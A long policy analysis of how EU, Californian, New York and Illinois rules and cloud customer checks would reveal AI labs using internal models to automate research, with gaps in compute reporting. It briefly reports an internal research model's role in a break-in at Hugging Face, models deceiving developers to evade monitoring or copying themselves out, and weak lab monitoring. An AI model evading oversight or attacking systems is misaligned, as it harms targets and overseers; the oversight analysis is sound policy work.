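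By September 2026, OpenAI had found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) starts from this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. Her claim is more cautious than Pistillo's general rule that the Act applies to systems used in-house, and it is easier to defend while no court has ruled.

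Geography may limit the Act more than any of these arguments do. The Act refers to "own use in the Union", and most of the leading labs do much of their research in the United States. Apollo Research suggests the Act could still apply if a foreign lab's staff in the EU use the system, or if they use output that the system produced abroad. On that reading, a lab with researchers in Paris would come under the Act, though it might be able to keep its research model away from them. A lab whose agents and researchers all worked in California would have a much stronger case for staying outside the Act.

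Even on the wide reading, the first notice could come late. The guidelines expect notice from companies that are training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A lab that trained a model only for its own use could argue that it owed no notice until its staff started using the model, whereas a model meant for sale would be reportable before training began.

### What the Code of Practice adds

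The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must explain how it complies by other means and may face more requests for information. Signatories write a framework describing how they assess and limit serious risks. Before placing a model on the market, they write a Model Report, which covers the model's abilities and test results and explains why they consider the risks acceptable.

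Two passages in the Code come close to covering acceleration. As Pistillo points out, a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The Code separately lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories must assess it.

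A regulator reading these reports should therefore learn that a lab's models are helping to build their successors, and something about what the lab plans next. But the lab doesn't have to say how much the models are helping, because it is only required to give descriptions, and the one about future development need only be "high-level". A lab could write that its researchers use the model extensively for coding and experiments, which would be true whether its research was going 10% faster or twice as fast.

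The Code also requires updates, which could make up for the compute notice being sent only once. According to Kwon and Casper, a signatory must revise its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or can use more inference compute. It must also reassess the risk when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. The company judges whether either condition is met. A research agent that improves a little every week might never trigger an update, although the changes would add up over a few months.

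These triggers can miss an increase in the compute a lab gives its research agents, as the hypothetical lab from the US proposal shows. The lab would already have notified the Commission of its large spring training run, reporting a total of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. In summer it doubles the compute for its research agents by reassigning chips that had been serving customers. If the agents use the same model and tools, and each works as before, the lab is running more copies of the model but the model's capabilities have not changed. The lab would owe no new notice and could reasonably decide that its Model Report needed no update.

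### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million; under the guidelines, the higher amount applies. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

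Lawmakers left the AI Act's compute rules unchanged when they revised the law in July 2026, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the two-week limit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of the law to simplify it. Its main delay was for "high-risk" AI systems, for which technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that the deadline for systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

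Enforcement so far seems to focus more on accidents than on research. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, noted that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on the agenda for its 17 September meeting. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, which the AI Office takes to include major security breaches and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

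Almost everything a lab sends goes to the Commission in confidence. The public is entitled to a list of the models with systemic risk, but the list need not include compute totals or what the labs use the models for.

The European Commission is better placed than the public to check a lab's answers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the same access that the company's own staff have to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and order the company to switch off any logging of their work. Evaluators could therefore test the version that research agents use, which may have fewer restrictions than the one on sale. The regulation also allows emergency measures before formal proceedings begin, but the example it gives is keeping a model off the market, which would do little about a model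 the lab doesn't plan to sell.

Testing would show how good a model was at AI research, and repeated tests would show how quickly that ability was growing. To find out how much research the model was doing, officials would have to use their power to request information and ask, for instance, what share of the lab's chips ran research agents and how that had changed since spring. They would probably have to connect the question to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess systemic risk. The compute notice would give them no reason to ask, but they would have one if a Model Report disclosed that the lab used the model to develop its successor.

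## What do California, New York and Illinois learn about models used inside a lab?

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The law covers these models even if they are never sold, while the EU has left open whether its rules do. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used, and the summaries cover the risk of disaster, not the pace of research.

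### Compute decides only who is covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a score for each attempt) or other material modification. A lab that keeps refining the same base model may therefore cross the threshold even if the first run fell well short. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute.

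Most of the duties that concern internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company under the same control, so a small lab owned by a large technology group would count. An independent lab with very little revenue would be exempt from these duties, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, even though the Act's revenue threshold is much lower.

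California's law uses its compute threshold only to determine which developers it covers. Those developers don't have to tell the state how many operations they used to train a model, how many chips they have or what they run on them. When they release a model, they must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include the training compute. California therefore learns less about compute than the European Commission, which at least receives a total for each model.

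The threshold may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still fit the most advanced models and their developers. The review concerns which developers the law covers, and the department has no instruction to consider what those developers should report.

### What a lab must write about internal use

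Every large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The law does not define "extensively", so one lab might consider use extensive when a few teams let agents work on their code, and another when most of its staff had access.

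Like the framework in the FRONTIER Act, this one describes a procedure, not what the lab has done with its models. The confidential summaries come closer to showing that. A large developer must give the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response, a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its models in-house. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

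The law and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in the same terms, and the Act's sponsors have also copied the law's duty to send summaries. Faster research does not meet that definition, but it could make a catastrophe more likely by producing dangerous models sooner and leaving less time to check them. A lab that reasoned this way might discuss acceleration in its summary, while one that thought its agents were fast but harmless could report a low risk without mentioning their speed.

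The hypothetical lab from the earlier sections falls under SB 53 because of its spring training run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming it has enough revenue. In summer it doubles the compute for its research agents. Its next summary is due within three months on the default schedule, whereas the EU might receive nothing new. The lab should consider whether having twice as many agents makes an escape more likely. But if it believes its monitoring has kept up, the new summary could be much like the last one.

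A lab's own framework could require it to report more. The framework might treat automated AI research as a source of catastrophic risk and set a level of automation at which the company will reassess its safeguards. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so at that level it would have to carry out the assessment and send California a summary. It would also break the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. However, the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

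### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a field for whether the incident involved internal use. Most incidents qualify only if they have already hurt someone or caused a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

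These definitions leave out some serious events. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials agreed it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

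Employees might be a better source on acceleration than incident reports, because they see research speed up as it happens. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation.

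The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers narrowed this group with late amendments. A member of the safety team would qualify, but a researcher who trains models probably would not, even though that researcher might be the first to notice that a month's work now takes a week. California's general whistleblower law would still protect anyone who reported a violation.

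Employees are also limited in what they may report. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Rapid progress alone meets neither condition. But a misleading summary would break the law, so an employee could report a lab for assuring California that its agents were closely supervised if the employee knew they were not.

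### What New York and Illinois add

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus among state lawmakers around making developers write and publish safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws already passed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Registration should give officials a list of the companies they oversee, which California's law doesn't provide. Officials will learn of accidents sooner because of the shorter deadline, but it won't reveal a change in research speed that causes no accident.

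Illinois has added a check on what companies claim. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they follow their own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported before the governor signed the bill in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require such audits every year, starting in 2028.

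An audit could incidentally produce useful evidence of acceleration. To check that a lab had reviewed a model's risks before using it extensively in-house, the auditor would need to know when extensive use began. A few years of such dates would show whether new models were reaching the lab's researchers at shorter intervals. But the auditor's job is to judge compliance, so perhaps nobody would compare the dates. The evidence might also come too late, since OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

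The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared the three laws in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular safety measures into law, but a less persuasive defence of the current reports, because lawmakers also had to decide in advance what labs should disclose. They chose a few kinds of catastrophe and did not include the speed of research.

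### Who reads the filings

On the default schedule, a large developer would have sent California about three summaries of the risks from using its models internally by the end of November 2026. The public may never learn what they contained, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know".

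Other parts of government might not see the internal-use summaries either. The law lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower complaints to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The law requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The office's annual report, due from January 2027, must include anonymised information about incidents but doesn't have to cover the summaries. An official who noticed signs of acceleration in a summary would have no clear instructions about whom to tell.

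The office would also have trouble following up, because SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more detail, question a lab's staff or test a model. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. By contrast, the AI Office in Brussels can demand information and evaluate models, and the abandoned US rule would have let officials send new questions every quarter.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism applies especially to internal use, because journalists can't compare a confidential summary with what a lab's employees tell them.

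Supporters of the law see it as a way to produce evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising on basic choices such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also wrote that California would have to respond to recursive self-improvement, by which they mean AI fully automating AI research and possibly causing an "intelligence explosion".

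Governments and labs appear to compete for the same experts, judging by where the study's contributors now work. Michael Chen, one of the writers, is at California's Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person who knows the law well. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### What a good internal-use report would contain

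SB 53 does not say what an internal-use summary should look like. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for the evaluation and safety teams who would write the reports. It notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was publicly announced.

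Under the guide, a lab would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the model was safe to use. The report could usually concentrate on the lab's most capable or most dangerous internal model. For each threat, the lab would give specific indicators of the factors that could lead to harm, and describe its safeguards and the remaining risk. The threats include both the model itself and insiders who misuse a model. The lab would generally give regulators the indicators about insiders in confidence, because publishing them could help someone plan an attack.

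This would improve on a fixed calendar because officials who received a report each time a lab began using a better model could see how long each generation lasted and how much more capable the next one was. That would measure research speed more closely than anything the state laws require. The reports would still miss the hypothetical lab's summer, when the number of agents doubled but the model stayed the same, unless the lab considered the additional agents a greater risk. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote the guide to control risk, and a lab could follow it closely without estimating how much faster its research had become.

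The closest public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers unreleased models, describes the review a model goes through before internal use, and explains in detail how Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company. It also lists the weaknesses of its own argument. The changes it reports to the company's safety policy include an updated threshold for automated AI research, which shows that a company can revise the standard by which it judges itself.

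Anthropic's report addresses acceleration directly, which California's SB 53 does not. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its best models were in extensive internal use and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A California official who read this public report would have learned more about acceleration than SB 53 requires any lab to disclose.

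### What an outside reader could confirm

California's filings are confidential, so outsiders can't check their accuracy. Outsiders can get some idea from Anthropic's report, because METR read a fuller, private version and published its opinion of two sections.

METR's first review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the private report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards. They did not think Anthropic's methods could reliably detect a higher risk.

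They read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. California asks for a summary of each assessment rather than the full assessment, so officials could be misled in the same way even if no lab lied.

The second review, published on 5 November, covered automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that this part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much better access for the new review. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let METR talk to researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models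 Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private reports also gave different impressions of how much the research had sped up. Brinsa explains that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A lab could accurately use Anthropic's public wording in a summary for California, but the official reading it would not know how close the lab was to a factor of 2.

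Brinsa writes that METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, a government that had received exact training compute figures for every Anthropic model would not have found the cause of the speed-up in them. METR got more help from the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place models the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

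Even with this access, METR could not measure the acceleration precisely. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. An emergency agency is unlikely to be able to resolve these uncertainties from a short summary.

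Timing was also a problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that now seemed long but would have seemed harmless a year earlier. METR's correction came almost four months after 15 July.

Comparing several labs would be harder still. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. She worries that enthusiasm for auditing exceeds what the science can yet support. SB 53 does little to help, because each developer chooses its own methods and, within reason, its own schedule. If one lab reported that its agents had made research "significantly faster" and another that they had "greatly assisted" its staff, California would not know which had accelerated more.

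### What California may ask for next

Newsom's administration has since proposed going much further. A state report published on 18 November recommends that California set basic safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also widen incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and require transparency into automated AI research. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

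Newsom has already signed two bills that could supply some of the inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The transparency proposal could fill the largest gap in SB 53, depending on what labs would have to disclose. A limit on self-improvement would need even better information, because officials would have to measure self-improvement to enforce it. The wording of the limit would also matter. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A lab whose staff still approved each major decision might fall outside that description, even if its agents did nearly all the work and its research was several times faster than before.

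## What would customer checks by cloud providers add?

Labs write most of the reports their governments receive, and officials have little to compare them with. When a lab rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them has a separate record of how many the lab used and for how long. A know-your-customer rule requires a cloud provider to verify who its customers are, as banks must, and sometimes to report what they do. The US government has worked on such rules since 2021, but all of them are meant to identify foreign customers. Officials would learn nothing from them about an American lab that sped up its research on rented American chips. A rule that covered American labs would let officials check how much rented compute a lab had used, though usually not what for.

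### Rules written for foreign customers

The earliest proposal for customer checks, Executive Order 13984, was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. These hackers could switch providers and destroy the evidence before investigators caught up. President Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. Under President Biden's later Executive Order 14110, providers would also have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks.

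Commerce proposed one rule to implement both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was published on 29 January 2024, three days after the department sent its survey to AI developers. It would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all new customers, but to verify the identities of only the foreign ones. If an American company opened an account, the provider would have had to verify someone's identity only if the account gained a foreign owner or the company resold some of its access to a foreigner. "Owner" included anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it.

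A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Foreign resellers would have had the same 15 days to tell the provider, which would then have had to inform the government within 30 days of the transaction. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. The Bureau could then have asked about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer.

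If a French lab had rented American chips, the provider's report would have given US officials much the same information as the European Commission gets from its compute notices. It would also have arrived sooner than the quarterly reports that Commerce later proposed for domestic developers. But the provider would have had to report only if a customer trained a large model of the kind the rule covered. A foreign lab that rented chips only to run thousands of research agents would not have triggered a report.

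The Bureau left the definition of that kind of model to later rules, saying only that it might include a threshold for pre-training compute. It was also unclear how much providers would have to investigate. They had to report what they knew, and the Bureau counted a provider as knowing something if it was aware of a "high probability" that it was true or deliberately avoided the facts. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group that represents providers, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would have made the rule easier to follow, but a provider's report would have been no more reliable than the customer's word.

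In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks. They advised the Bureau to delay the AI reporting until allied countries agreed to complementary rules, presumably because customers could otherwise train their models on foreign clouds.

Commerce never finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect training reports. But the identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle revive them separately.

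### From reporting customers to refusing them

Washington has since concentrated on keeping Chinese companies from buying or renting advanced chips. Export controls traditionally apply to shipping goods, but a company that rents a chip over the internet never receives it. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote use too. The bill defines remote access as access "by a foreign person through a network connection", where Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Lobby's page tracking the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*, gives the House vote as 369 to 22 and lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to its banking committee.

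Two members of the House introduced a narrower bill in June, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse of their services. The sponsors were concerned about foreign adversaries renting computing power that they cannot buy. An American lab that hands its research to AI agents is not misusing the service, so its provider would have no reason to report the lab.

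Commerce then issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

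Data centre operators can hardly comply without finding out where their customers and their customers' parent companies are based, so in practice the rule requires a customer check. But once an operator has confirmed that a customer is American, the rule gives it no reason to ask what the customer is doing.

One part of the rule could give the government information about American labs. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for buyers and users headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. If an American lab equipped a data centre in Malaysia under this exclusion, the government would learn about the chips. Like the cluster reports proposed in 2024, these reports would reveal growth in capacity but not its purpose, and they would miss any capacity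 the lab added in the United States.

### What a provider can see

Congress could extend customer checks to American labs. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), while Biden's order was still in force. They wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers who use enough compute to train the most advanced models, and to check what those customers tell the government. They examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what information was available.

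Billing records are the most reliable source. They show which chips a customer rented, how many and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. From these records, a provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second can complete at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If a lab reported no training run above 10^26 operations that month, the provider could confirm that those chips could not have completed one.

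Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines, mainly to keep the equipment working. Some record how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory. A customer could alter these patterns to hide what it was doing, but doing so would probably slow its work. Providers normally can't inspect the customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep both private.

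This information would improve on labs' own reports. Officials could compare a lab's reported training compute with its provider's records, and would notice if the lab doubled the number of chips it rented. They would be much less likely to notice if the lab put the same chips to a different use. If the hypothetical lab from earlier sections rented all its chips, its summer shift from serving customers to running research agents would not change its bill.

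Network traffic might give a cloud provider a clue that a lab had moved chips from serving customers to research. Answers to customers have to leave the data centre, while agents running experiments exchange much of their data with other machines inside it. The provider might therefore suspect a move to research if external traffic fell while the chips stayed just as busy. But the lab might equally have started a large training run, which also needs little contact with the internet.

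### How well a provider can tell jobs apart

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into four stages, which are design, training, enhancement (refining a trained model) and deployment. Researchers try out different models, algorithms and datasets during design, so that stage includes most of the experiments that matter for acceleration. They conclude that providers could probably detect large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference, but they make no such claim for design.

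Large pre-training runs are the easiest jobs for a cloud provider to recognise. In 2024, such a run would typically have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate throughout, with regular patterns of communication between them. Research experiments have no such recognisable pattern. Many are small training runs, which a provider might not be able to distinguish from the work of a commercial customer adapting a small model for its own product.

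The best test result in the paper is 95% accuracy. Researchers trained software to tell apart ten types of model using technical measurements from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at MIT. Other studies reached similar accuracy on different kinds of computing work, some using only a record of each job's power draw. All of them date from 2017 to 2022, before AI agents did much research.

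Heim and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly created the test jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tried only a few arrangements of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may be too low for a system that reports customers to a regulator. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were large training runs, software that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 of the large runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of every six flags would be wrong.

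The tests measured how well software could identify the kind of model a job involved. Even with more accurate software, a regulator would still not know who was using the model and why, which matters most for acceleration. Chips do the same sort of work when a model writes code for a paying customer as when it writes code for the lab's next training run. A small experiment also looks the same to the provider whether a researcher or an agent designed it.

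Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are using the hardware for. The provider would compare these declarations with its own measurements and investigate any mismatch. A lab could then declare how many of its chips were running research agents, and the provider could check that those chips were running a model rather than training one. But the provider would still have to take the lab's word that the model was doing research.

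Confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. It uses protected areas of a chip to let customers prove facts about the software they run without revealing the code or data. A lab could perhaps prove that a particular internal model had run on certain chips for a certain number of hours. Heim and colleagues thought the technology would need further development before providers could offer it widely for checking AI work.

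Some customers will also try to hide what they are doing. The paper compares this to "structuring" in banking, where criminals split a large payment into several small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. A lab could similarly divide a training run among several providers, so the paper recommends that providers use a standard format that lets regulators combine their reports. Automated research may not need hiding, because the paper suggests that providers ignore the vast majority of jobs and examine only the largest, and thousands of small experiments would go unexamined.

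### Labs that supply their own chips

Some of the largest AI developers have no outside provider to check them. Google DeepMind belongs to the company that runs Google Cloud, and Meta builds data centres mainly for its own use. Heim and colleagues count a company that supplies its own computing as a compute provider, and argue that a lab should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal.

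Under such a rule, Google's infrastructure staff would have to report on Google's researchers. The report could be useful, because the staff would have the same kinds of records as a commercial provider and could probably see more of what each job was for. But it would come from the same company as the lab's own report, so officials would need to inspect the records themselves to get an independent check.

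The 2024 proposal did not cover domestic labs' own training, because its training reports concerned work done for a foreign person. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer in a building owned by someone else. The company must report, but the building's owner does not have to. If a rule for domestic labs followed the same principle, a lab that installed its own chips in a rented building would have to report on itself. Its landlord might know how much electricity it used, but would have no billing records showing how many hours each chip had run.

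If a lab rents from several companies, each provider's records would show only part of its computing. Heim and colleagues describe Anthropic, for example, as a partner of both Amazon and Google. If Anthropic moved its experiments from Amazon's chips to Google's, Google might report a sharp rise in use even though Anthropic was doing no more research than before. A regulator would have to add up the records from every provider, along with any chips the lab owned, to tell whether the lab's total compute had grown.

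## How much of a lab's computing would a rule about single large training runs catch?

Most compute reporting rules are based on the compute used to train one model. At a leading lab, that is a small part of the total. In 2024, OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research computing budget on the final training runs of its released models, according to the best public estimate. The share was higher at two Chinese companies, but still under a quarter. Much of the rest paid for experiments, which are a large part of the work a lab gives AI agents when it automates its research.

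### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI started its OpenAI estimate with the company's total spending on compute, taken from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so put the actual cost in 2024 at $2 billion. It then combined training and research into one figure of $5 billion, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so its cloud spending covers nearly all the compute it had.

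Second, Epoch AI estimated what the final training runs had cost. It looked at models released up to the end of March 2025, since a lab usually trains a model some months before releasing it. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought its training had probably used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion, though the chip count, duration and price are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the released models together was about $500 million.

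The other $4.5 billion went to trial runs, basic research, the generation of synthetic data (training material written by AI models) and models that OpenAI never released. No public figures show how much went to each. An unreleased model might have needed a training run large enough to report, and Epoch AI's method would include that run in the $4.5 billion. Large runs could therefore have used more than a tenth of OpenAI's compute.

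The share caught could also be lower, because most of the released models were fairly small. If each H100 had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40% of it, GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in the 2023 US order. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main product for much of 2024, is 1 to 5 × 10^25, which meets the EU's threshold but not the US one. GPT-4o mini probably took no more than 10^25.

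A developer could have introduced one of the most important training methods of recent years, the one used to make OpenAI's o-series, without making any run that a 10^26 FLOP rule would cover. The o-series were OpenAI's first reasoning models, and they arrived at roughly the same time as the faster rise in AI capabilities that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI made them by further training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using between 1% and 30% of the original model's training compute. Even on the highest estimates for both GPT-4o and the additional training, the total is 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

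The spending figures rely on projections for the last three months of 2024, because OpenAI prepared the documents that September. Accounts that became public later are compatible with the figures. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, including salaries and other costs, which is enough to include $5 billion of compute.

### What newer figures add

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs, disclosed their spending on research compute as part of listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) applied the OpenAI method to both labs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year, with 22.6% going to final training runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs. The figure for OpenAI was 9.6%.

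These estimates are rough. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo family the company's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid to outside computing services, so its true share was lower if it also did research on its own machines.

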